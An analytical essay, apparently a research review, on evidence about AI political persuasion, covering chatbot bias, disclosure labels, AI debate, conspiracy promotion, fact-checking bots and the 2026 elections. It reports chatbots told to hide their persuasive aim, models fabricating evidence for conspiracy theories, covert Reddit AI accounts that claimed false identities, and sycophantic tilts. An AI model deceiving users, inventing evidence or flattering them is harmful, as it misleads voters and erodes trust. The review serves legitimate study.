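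The researchers measured only ChatGPT's answers, so we don't know whether the tilt changed anyone's mind. ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards what users already believed, whereas most alarmed arguments involve an AI moving people towards a view that someone else has chosen. Barnes predicted something like this in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She argued that if developers train AI on simple customer feedback, it will tend to tell people what they want to hear and entrench their existing biases, even if nobody is trying to build a persuasive system. This would make society more divided without helping anyone take it over, which is closer to her worry about ideological groups that stop listening to one another than to a politician winning over the electorate. However, the tilt was only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a long way from that kind of division.

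The Dutch election is a more worrying example. According to Erikson, the Netherlands' data protection authority warned voters not to take voting advice from chatbots after it found that popular ones recommended two of the 15 parties far too often. Their answers left out the middle ground and made Dutch politics look much more polarised than it was. In a later study of the March 2026 municipal elections, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, probably because they had little information about the local ones. Such biases can affect a result even if nobody planned them, because a small party can lose votes when few people have written about it.

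Influence of this kind can also change quickly. The Princeton team repeated its study with 167 users about a week after the midterms, putting the questions in the past tense where that made sense. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers to questions about whom to vote for, compared with 2 of 576 before the election. Most of the 34 favoured Democrats. ChatGPT had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into it, in answering 78% of such questions before the election, but did so for none afterwards.

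The past tense may explain some of the change, since "who should I have voted for?" is a less sensitive question once the polls have closed. But the official source also disappeared, which suggests that ChatGPT's caution depended at least partly on special arrangements for the election. An audit of a chatbot in one month is therefore weak evidence of how it will answer in the next.

### Using AI and relying on it

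People can use AI constantly without believing it on political questions, so usage figures measure only how many people could be influenced. In the British figures, about 14% of voters were open to letting a chatbot help them decide how to vote, and about 5% had tried it. The share whose vote changed as a result must be smaller still, perhaps much smaller, since many people probably ask a chatbot to confirm a choice they have already made.

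A small share of voters can still matter in some electoral systems. If the one in ten Dutch citizens who planned to ask a chatbot all did so, and one in five of them changed their vote as a result, 2% of the vote would move, or about three of the 150 seats in the lower house. The one in five is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in fifty, less than half a seat would move.

An AI also has to give voting advice before people can defer to that advice. ChatGPT almost never gave any before the American midterms, but Erikson found that popular chatbots would advise people who asked, often after learning more about their views. Claude suggested candidates to watch after learning very little. The findings are compatible because the American study sent fixed questions to one product in the last days before the election, whereas a person who really wants an answer can keep asking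 or try another chatbot.

The writing experiment is the clearest evidence of people deferring to AI on political matters. Participants moved towards the AI's bias despite being told about it. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in the report by UNN that they had warned people "before and after to be careful" but nothing had helped. However, accepting an assistant's wording while finishing a task is different from deciding to trust its political judgment, and the writers may not have felt that they were taking advice.

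Barnes's assistant bot requires a deeper form of reliance, in which users who trust it on everyday questions also come to trust it on questions they can't check. This seems plausible, since we trust human experts in much the same way. But people may also keep the two kinds of trust separate, as they do when they rely on a mechanic whose politics they dislike. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether trust carries over from practical questions to political ones, and the case for influence through everyday assistants depends heavily on whether it does.

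### An opinionated spouse

Barnes expected the main effect of AI persuasion to resemble that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse. She suggested measuring what charismatic people can achieve with enough time by looking at how well the best politicians do when they canvass in person and how much spouses change each other's views. A spouse's influence is hard to measure because people tend to marry someone who already agrees with them.

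The eight-week experiment counts against a simple version of her argument, in which influence follows from interaction time. Two months with the chatbot had far less influence than one conversation about the policy did, so time spent with it on other things apparently adds little.

But the chatbot in the experiment was not much like a spouse. It mentioned a policy only when the user did, whereas an opinionated spouse brings up politics unprompted, and their partner can't easily avoid the subject for eight weeks. People also want their partner's approval, and couples share friends and often get their news together, none of which applies to the chatbot. It was more like a tactful colleague who keeps strong views private until someone raises the subject, and we wouldn't expect such a colleague to change many minds in two months either.

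A fairer test would use companions that people were already attached to, have them raise political subjects as often as a real partner might, and follow the users for a year or more. It should also count how many people stopped using their companion, because an overbearing chatbot is easier to leave than an overbearing spouse, and Barnes's scenario works only if people don't want to leave. Such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically, since the researchers would have to exploit people's affection for the companion to change their politics.

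## What rival messages, warnings and competing AIs do

In most persuasion experiments, nobody presents the opposing case. In ordinary life, participants would also hear from rival campaigns, journalists, friends and perhaps a second chatbot. Sceptics expect this counter-persuasion to remove much of the persuasive effect. They argue that rival campaigns with the same tools will cancel each other out, that audiences will learn to resist, and that other AIs will expose lies.

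### Rival campaigns with unequal audiences

Most political decisions are contests. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opposing sides in a dispute over legislation or investment compete to persuade the people who will decide it, and that charities compete for the same donors. The outcome depends on how much more persuasive one side is than the other, so AI might not give any side an advantage if they all have the same AI.

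Some sceptics go further and expect AI persuasion to favour established institutions, because governments, large companies and mainstream media have more money and better access to technology than fringe propagandists, and so can use AI more effectively. Early commercial chatbots fitted this prediction. GPT-4 would debunk the claim that the 2020 American election was stolen, but refused to defend it. The prediction looks weaker now, because several leading models will argue for conspiracy theories on request, and propagandists can cheaply make free models more persuasive. Even if the prediction were true, it would be only partly reassuring, since institutions with much better AI could drown out legitimate dissent as well as lies.

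A more basic reply is that two equally persuasive campaigns don't cancel out if one reaches more people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that campaign A reaches 20% of voters, campaign B reaches 10%, and each message moves everyone who receives it the same number of points towards its sender. Average opinion then moves towards A.

| Points moved per exposure | A's effect on average opinion | B's effect on average opinion | Result |
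|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for both campaigns | 0.4 | 0.2 | A gains 0.2 |
| 10 for both, because both use AI | 2.0 | 1.0 | A gains 1.0 |
| 2 for A and 10 for B, because only B uses AI | 0.4 | 1.0 | B gains 0.6 |

When both sides switch to AI, A's lead grows from 0.2 points to 1.0. The lead equals the effect of one exposure multiplied by the difference in reach, so anything that makes both campaigns more persuasive widens it. B would need an AI twice as persuasive as A's to match A. A smaller campaign can overtake a larger one by adopting AI first, but only until the larger one adopts it too.

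Reaching some of the same people as A doesn't help B much. If the two audiences overlap at random, 2% of voters hear both messages, 18% hear only A's and 8% hear only B's. Even if the messages cancel out completely for the 2%, A still gains 1.0 points.

The fivefold increase is probably too large. If AI were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement, as Chen, Kalla and Le found, A's lead would grow only from 0.2 points to 0.3. A's audience may also be mostly people who already agree with A and can't be persuaded much further. So giving both sides equal tools can enlarge an existing advantage, but only modestly unless AI is far more persuasive than what it replaces.

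Rival campaigns with equal reach can still polarize voters. If each campaign reaches 20% of voters, all of them already its supporters, average opinion stays the same but the two audiences move 20 points further apart. That would bring society closer to the closed ideological groups that Barnes feared, even though neither side would have gained an advantage.

### Hearing both sides

There is some evidence that a debate helps voters work out which side is right, which takes more than two campaigns that cancel out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and then chose again. The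 share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements and participants could question it, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Even after the debate, people did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. When the researchers asked afterwards about a related claim that the AIs had not debated, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between AIs than after hearing from a single AI adviser, even if they had held strong beliefs beforehand.

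Carro and colleagues gave both sides equal space and showed every reader both. A campaign with twice its rival's audience has no reason to agree to equal space or exposure.

### Labels, disclosures and warnings

David Rand told AIhub that one challenge now is to help people recognise and resist AI persuasion. The simplest way to try is to label messages as AI-generated. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

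The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label changed the effect by an estimated 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

Calling the AI an expert may have made the label flattering. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a plainer label in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to hide that aim. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card identifying the chatbot as AI, followed by a banner that stayed on the screen throughout. For a third group, the card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

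Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and only 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The AI label probably failed because 98 to 99% of participants in every group, labelled or not, knew they had been talking to an AI. Days after the experiment ended, a rule in the European Union's AI Act took effect that requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. On this evidence, the rule will do little to reduce persuasion unless regulators also make persuaders disclose the chatbot's purpose.

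A warning can also work without anyone revealing the chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. They warned some participants that language models can sound confident while presenting only one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Everyone then talked about politics with a chatbot, which argued against most participants' existing views. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48% (plausible range 37 to 60%). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference.

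The reductions were small in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in the first experiment and a little over 3 in the second. The warning apparently made people more careful about this kind of conversation, but it did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally.

Other warnings have failed, including those about the biased writing assistant and those used in the conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts*. Presenting the conspiracy conversations as a debate with the AI also made little difference.

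The topic may explain part of the difference. Policy questions usually have decent evidence on both sides, so someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side has good reason to discount what it says. But a specific fact that contradicts a conspiracy theory counts against the theory whatever the AI's motives. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently when an AI is trying to change factual beliefs. None of these experiments tested whether a warning protects people from an AI that invents its evidence.

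Even a successful warning leaves a sizeable effect. After full disclosure, an effect of 6.3 points remained, which is close to what professional canvassers achieved in the contests with AI, though the issues were different. In the example of campaigns A and B, a warning that halved the effect of both AIs would cut A's lead from 1.0 points to 0.5.

### Whether warnings would reach people

Participants in these studies could hardly miss the warnings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the card on screen for at least ten seconds before anyone could continue. Most people are used to clicking past notices on their phones, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept that a disclosure may lose its effect once users have seen it many times.

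The persuader also has little reason to disclose voluntarily, because people who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A government could require disclosure, but a campaign willing to deceive voters might lie in it too, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Anonymous operators and foreign intelligence agencies would presumably ignore the law.

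The general warning avoids this difficulty, because a school, a newspaper or the chatbot's own maker could deliver it. But Orchinik and Rand showed it to people just before a conversation about politics. We don't know whether people would remember it months later, especially if they had opened the chatbot to plan a holiday and it slipped in a remark about taxes. Warnings are therefore more promising against overt persuasion than stealth persuasion.

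The experiments may underestimate the effect of disclosure because participants were paid and had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card, only 15 left before the conversation began. An unpaid voter might close the window on learning that a chatbot has secret instructions to change their opinion. Disclosure would then reduce the campaign's audience as well as its effect on those who stayed.

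### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The hope that AI will expose lies rests partly on the idea that accurate arguments have an advantage. That hope gained support when Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought facts were almost useless against such beliefs, because believers want to believe. But according to MIT Sloan, the researchers warned that someone could use the same technology to convince people of conspiracies.

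Later experiments supported the warning. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when arguing in favour. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

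Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted the conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it, which fits the earlier finding that listeners rarely notice false claims.

Accuracy helped in some ways. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it. After an AI argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points with three models and fell with the fourth, and none of the rises was clearly more than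 chance.

People may be reluctant to post something that could embarrass them later. If so, false beliefs would spread less readily between people than accurate ones, even if chatbots were equally good at instilling both. But these were mock posts, and people can vote based on a belief they would never post.

Debunking the theories had a much clearer advantage over promoting them when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Under that instruction, the model raised belief by 4.6 points when assigned to argue for the theories and lowered it by 11.0 when assigned to argue against them. The increase was smaller partly because the model sometimes set out to defend a theory and ended up arguing against it. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering.

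Whoever runs an AI decides whether to restrict it in this way. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to promote them. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore stop most customers from using its model to spread such theories. Such restrictions don't stop a developer that wants to mislead its own users, or someone who downloads a free model and removes its safeguards.

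Accurate AI also has to act quickly, because false stories often spread before anyone has the facts to refute them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations with an AI in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else, and by about 6 compared with a list of the known facts.

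In conversations about the shooting at Trump, when almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet. An AI can apparently slow the spread of a false story before investigators finish their work. The evidence was mixed on whether the conversations made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about other events one to two months later.

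### What one AI needs to correct another

One AI can undo another's persuasion under favourable conditions. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues told participants who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory that it had misled them. An AI then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

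The second AI responded immediately, knew exactly what the first had said, and spoke to people who had just learned that the first had lied. A correction in ordinary life needs similar advantages. The second AI must be independent of the first, have the listener's trust, and be able to see the claim.

A copy of the same model can serve as an independent check. In one of their experiments, Costello and colleagues used copies of GPT-4o for both the deception and the correction, and giving the second copy honest instructions was enough for the correction to work. If the same propagandist controlled both copies, the second would be useless as a check.

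However, a second model may not help if both learned the same falsehood in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. Someone who consults three companies' chatbots may therefore get fewer than three independent opinions.

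*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This probably overstates how alike the models are. The study measured every forecast against the same outcomes, so an event that nobody expected would produce similar errors even among forecasters with nothing else in common.

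People can't safely leave the judging to another AI either. When Carro and colleagues had weaker models judge debates, most of the models did not gain nearly as much accuracy as people did, and some became less accurate.

Distrust is less of an obstacle to fact-checking than political division might suggest, at least once people are listening. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built one fact-checking chatbot that used left-leaning news sources and another that used right-leaning ones. In their first experiment, every participant used both. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, whichever chatbot gave them. The main exception was that when a true headline favoured the side a participant opposed, the chatbot using that side's sources raised trust less.

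In their second experiment, participants chose which chatbot to use, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Users of the social media platform X may sort themselves similarly. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites research showing that people who ask Grok, X's own chatbot, to check posts lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity, a rival, lean Democratic. So if one side's AI lies, the people it misleads may be the least likely to consult the other side's AI.

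People who trust a fact-checker can also be misled by its mistakes. When the chatbots built by He and colleagues wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it. The chatbots, which the researchers had designed for the task, were right 80 to 91% of the time. Users can't easily learn to do without such help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the conversations gave people no lasting skill at spotting falsehoods themselves.

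Getting the claim to the second AI is probably the hardest part. This is easiest on a public platform such as X, where anyone can tag Grok under a post and usually get an answer within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check posts between February and September 2025. The answers were about as reliable as a person's would be. Wack and Warren report that on 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

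Grok covers many more posts than Community Notes, the older system on X in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's work. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in early 2026, and only 3.3% displayed a note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged about half of the posts to be true. Community Notes cannot help with those, because X does not display notes that confirm a post. This leaves a gap for a propagandist who only wants people to doubt accurate reports.

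But someone has to doubt a post before they ask Grok about it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok's replies seldom reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. About 77% of the users appeared only once, though the sample will have missed many of each person's requests.

Private conversations offer even less opportunity for correction. If a companion chatbot spends months arguing for a political party, no other AI can respond unless the user copies the arguments into another chat, and a user who trusts the companion has little reason to do so. An official who consults a single AI adviser is in a similar position. A second AI could monitor the conversation, but someone would have to install it, give it access to private messages and keep it independent of whoever controls the first. Every statement might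 pass a fact-check, so to catch paltering the monitor would also have to detect what the first AI had left out.

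## From changed opinions to changed political outcomes

Even if an AI campaign changes some people's opinions and no rival changes them back, it still has to turn those opinions into enough votes in the right places to change who governs. Ordinary campaigns lose most of their effect before that point.

### Opinions and votes

People can change their opinions without changing their votes. A voter who comes to agree with one party's housing policy may care more about taxes, or may have voted for the other party since the age of 18. Others change their minds but don't vote.

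During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people. They showed participants campaign advertisements, then asked what they thought of the candidates and how they intended to vote. The average advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were small for both attack and positive ads, and in both battleground and safe states. Participants saw the advertisements as part of the survey, so a lack of exposure can't be the main explanation. Most already had a view of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a short video did little to change it.

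Field experiments are even less encouraging for campaigners. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 of them, on methods such as canvassing, phone calls and post. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns did persuade people whom they contacted months before the election and surveyed soon afterwards, but the effect faded before voting day. They also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters who might be persuaded. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

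These results indicate how strongly party loyalty resists persuasion, but AI might overcome more of that resistance than a leaflet does. Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants intending to vote for her by 2.1 points, about three times the effect of the average 2016 advertisement. The exceptions suggest worrying most about referendums on unfamiliar questions, primaries and local judicial races, which should be easier to swing than a presidential election. Consistent with this, the same researchers found a much larger effect when they tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

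### From opinions to actions

The chatbot that changes the most minds may not change the most behaviour, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The researchers had 14,779 British adults talk to a chatbot for about seven minutes. Most of the chatbots had secret instructions to persuade the person to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The rest discussed a non-political topic. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

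The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Opinions moved much less. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

The researchers then checked whether the chatbot versions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05, close to zero. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so there was little variation to explain.

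As in earlier experiments, telling the chatbot to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act did better, at 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies did best.

The chatbot also changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who had. It therefore gained signatures mostly by mobilising existing supporters. Studies that measure only opinions would miss this effect, although a party can gain votes by turning out its own supporters as well as by converting opponents.

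Voting is harder than signing a petition, however. The participants signed within minutes, with the form in front of them, and didn't have to remember anything or leave the house. AI's effect on donations to Save the Children was undetectable after four and a half months. AI mobilisation is therefore most plausible in the last day or two before an election, and campaigns would still have to get people to reply.

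Some campaigns already use chatbots more for organising than for changing minds. Deseret News (2026) reports that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, used them to organise volunteers and attract social media influencers. According to CBS News, Convos, which runs texting chatbots for campaigns, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for them). The campaign can then use the scores to decide whom to contact again, which could be valuable even if the chatbot persuaded no one.

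### An election with five million voters

Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by one point, or 50,000 votes, with 2,525,000 to 2,475,000. B could overturn that lead by winning over 25,001 of A's voters, because each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B. B would need 50,001 extra votes if they all came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

B's campaign first tries open persuasion by showing every voter an advertisement for its chatbot. Chen and colleagues got a response rate of just under 1% when they offered people $1 to chat. At that rate, five million viewers would yield about 44,000 conversations. If each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect found in their survey, B would gain about 2,200 votes. Even if B took all of these votes from A, A's lead would fall only to about 45,600.

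The 5 points measure support for a policy, not a candidate. If we instead use the 2.1-point effect on voting intentions from the Harris experiment, B would gain about 930 votes, or perhaps a third of that if the conversations took place a month before the election.

Now suppose that B's allies control an assistant that 40% of voters use every day, and that it raises B's support among them by one percentage point. B would gain 20,000 votes. If all of them came from A, A's lead would shrink by 40,000 votes to 10,000. B would still lose this election, but would win one in which A had started with a lead of less than 0.8 points.

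The estimate of 20,000 votes is much less certain than it looks. It relies on the one-point effect from the eight-week experiment, which tested a single economic policy. The true effect could be anything from zero to about three points, and nobody knows how much of it would carry over to a vote. The calculation also assumes that the assistant pushes everyone towards B and that everyone responds. The assistant can't win votes from people who already support B, so if they make up half of its users, B gains 10,000 votes rather than 20,000.

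| Method | People influenced | Assumed effect | Votes gained by B | Result if all come from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised chatbot, policy effect | 44,000 | 5 points | 2,200 | A leads by 45,600 |
| Advertised chatbot, candidate effect | 44,000 | 2.1 points | 930 | A leads by 48,100 |
| Everyday assistant, all users | 2,000,000 | 1 point | 20,000 | A leads by 10,000 |
| Everyday assistant, A's supporters only | 1,000,000 | 1 point | 10,000 | A leads by 30,000 |
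| Everyday assistant, highest estimate | 2,000,000 | 3 points | 60,000 | B leads by 70,000 |

The 40% is also rather high for one company's product. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) describes an American survey in which about 40% of respondents had received election details from an AI search summary and 20% planned to use AI to look into a race. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information. The respondents who used AI were presumably using several companies' products, which would not all favour the same candidate unless someone controlled them all or they shared a bias.

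Mobilisation would change the calculation slightly. If all 44,000 conversations were with B's supporters and made each of them 10 percentage points more likely to vote (an invented figure), B would gain 4,400 votes. This would reduce A's lead by as much as persuading 2,200 of A's voters to switch to B.

Many countries elect their governments through local contests, so it also matters where the votes are. If the five million voters are divided equally among 50 districts, 20,000 votes switched from A to B and spread evenly come to 400 per district, which would flip only the districts that A would have won by less than 0.8 points. Concentrating on the close districts would help B, but only if B could tell in advance which ones they were.

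### The 2026 elections

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, the American midterms should have shown it. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that by early September researchers had identified at least 164 political ads made or altered with AI, with just under $80 million behind them. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the final total was over 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. Groups on the Republican side had produced about 90% of the ads. The real total is probably higher, because the researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI in the pictures.

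*AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one party would use AI much more than the other and might gain a systematic advantage, and that the Republicans were best placed to do so. The Republicans did use AI more for advertising, but they lost badly. Tadepalli adds that polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by the advertisements should have favoured the Republicans.

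This is good evidence that AI advertisements did not have an enormous effect, but it has little bearing on chatbots. The advertisements were videos, often of things that never happened. PolitiFact describes a series in which a lifelike copy of Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, made embarrassing speeches to passers-by. The experiments on AI persuasion give no reason to think that a fabricated scene persuades people better than a filmed one. Without AI, most of the money would presumably have gone on promoting other advertisements, so we should ask whether the AI versions worked better than those would have. We can't tell that from an election result.

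Polls that are off by four points also can't reveal a shift of less than one point. One could even use the same kind of reasoning to argue that AI persuasion works, since most of the texting chatbots that journalists described were used to support Democrats, who won.

The texting campaigns resemble the experiments more closely. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, sent 23,000 AI-assisted texts and got about 400 conversations, a rate of 1.7%. Tadepalli says that 10 to 20% of the people who responded to this campaign stayed for an hour or more. But CBS News attributes that figure to a partner at a different firm, which sells such chatbots, and the partner was describing the firm's own work. If the figure held for Parsi's campaign, between 40 and 80 people talked for an hour or more.

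A larger trial took place during Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot built with Convos to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted over 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and that over 10,000 replied. That is about 0.9%, nearly the same rate Chen and colleagues got with their $1 offer.

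According to one of the group's founders, most residents had still not decided how to vote less than two months before the election, so the race should have been favorable for persuasion. But if each reply led to a full conversation with a 5-point effect, the chatbot would have gained Taylor about 500 votes. She won by 20 points (Schultz, 2026, *Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court vote cements liberal control*). Even with only a million voters, that would be a lead of 200,000, so the chatbot can't have decided the result.

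### Propaganda accounts and the Reddit experiment

Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from foreign influence operations, in which governments or their allies pose as ordinary people online. OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. The people running these operations had strong motives and few scruples, yet they had little success. However, the report predates the models that beat champion debaters, and it covers only the operations that OpenAI caught.

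More recently, the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Tadepalli is probably right, but did not measure this. Such accounts may exist mainly to make a position look popular.

A covert experiment on Reddit is harder to dismiss. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran more than 30 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Anyone who changes their mind can award a "delta" to whoever persuaded them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release.

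For some comments, the system first used other models to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. It then drafted sixteen replies, had an AI judge compare them, and posted the winner after a random delay. In about 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience it did not have, such as being a trauma counsellor or an immigrant. According to public reports, the accounts received between 6 and 12 deltas each.

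So undisclosed AI can get people outside a paid study to say that it changed their minds. But people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for an argument, whereas most campaigns fail because they can't get people to engage with one. A delta may also mean that someone conceded a minor point, and the released comments don't show how many deltas human replies to the same posts would have earned. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the accounts' tactics rather than their effects, and the original researchers' paper is no longer public.

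The most worrying part of the episode may be that it came to light because the researchers disclosed it, which a propagandist would have no reason to do. The accounts had been arguing on the forum for four months. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had finished, and the moderators told the forum's users in April.

### What the lack of evidence shows

Simon and Tadepalli reach similar conclusions. Simon, writing two months before the midterms, reasoned from how hard it is to win attention and change settled views, while Tadepalli reasoned from what had happened. Simon expects the same difficulty to limit good uses of AI persuasion too, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

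If AI could shift the national vote by ten points towards whoever used it, we would probably have noticed by now. The absence of an obvious effect so far is therefore strong evidence against the most dramatic predictions about elections. But it is almost no evidence against a one-point effect, because elections with and without such an effect would look much the same.

An effect that small would be hard to detect even in a careful experiment. Ballots are secret, so researchers have to ask people how they voted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in a close race, they would need around 39,000 people in each of two groups, or somewhat fewer if they already knew a lot about the participants. The advertised chatbot's average effect on everyone who saw the invitation would be 0.04 points, because fewer than one viewer in a hundred would start a conversation. Detecting that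 would take about 20 million people per group, four times the electorate in the example.

Sceptics can fairly reply that an effect too small to detect is also too small to decide most elections. Campaigns could also run better tests, for example by randomly giving half of the people who reply to their texts a neutral assistant instead of a persuasive one. Detecting a 5-point effect would then take about 1,600 people per group, so the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin would have been more than enough.

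Campaigns are also new to using AI. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage". In *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) compared the situation to social media before Barack Obama's 2008 campaign and argued that no candidate had yet realised AI's potential. This inexperience is a reason not to treat 2026 as conclusive, but each major election in which campaigns use AI widely without a visible effect should make us more sceptical.

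Secrecy causes a further delay. *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. It cites the 2016 Trump campaign, which seemed to neglect data but turned out to have worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data. The public did learn late what the campaign had done, but this did not show that the method worked, and later experiments have found that personal data adds little to AI's persuasiveness.

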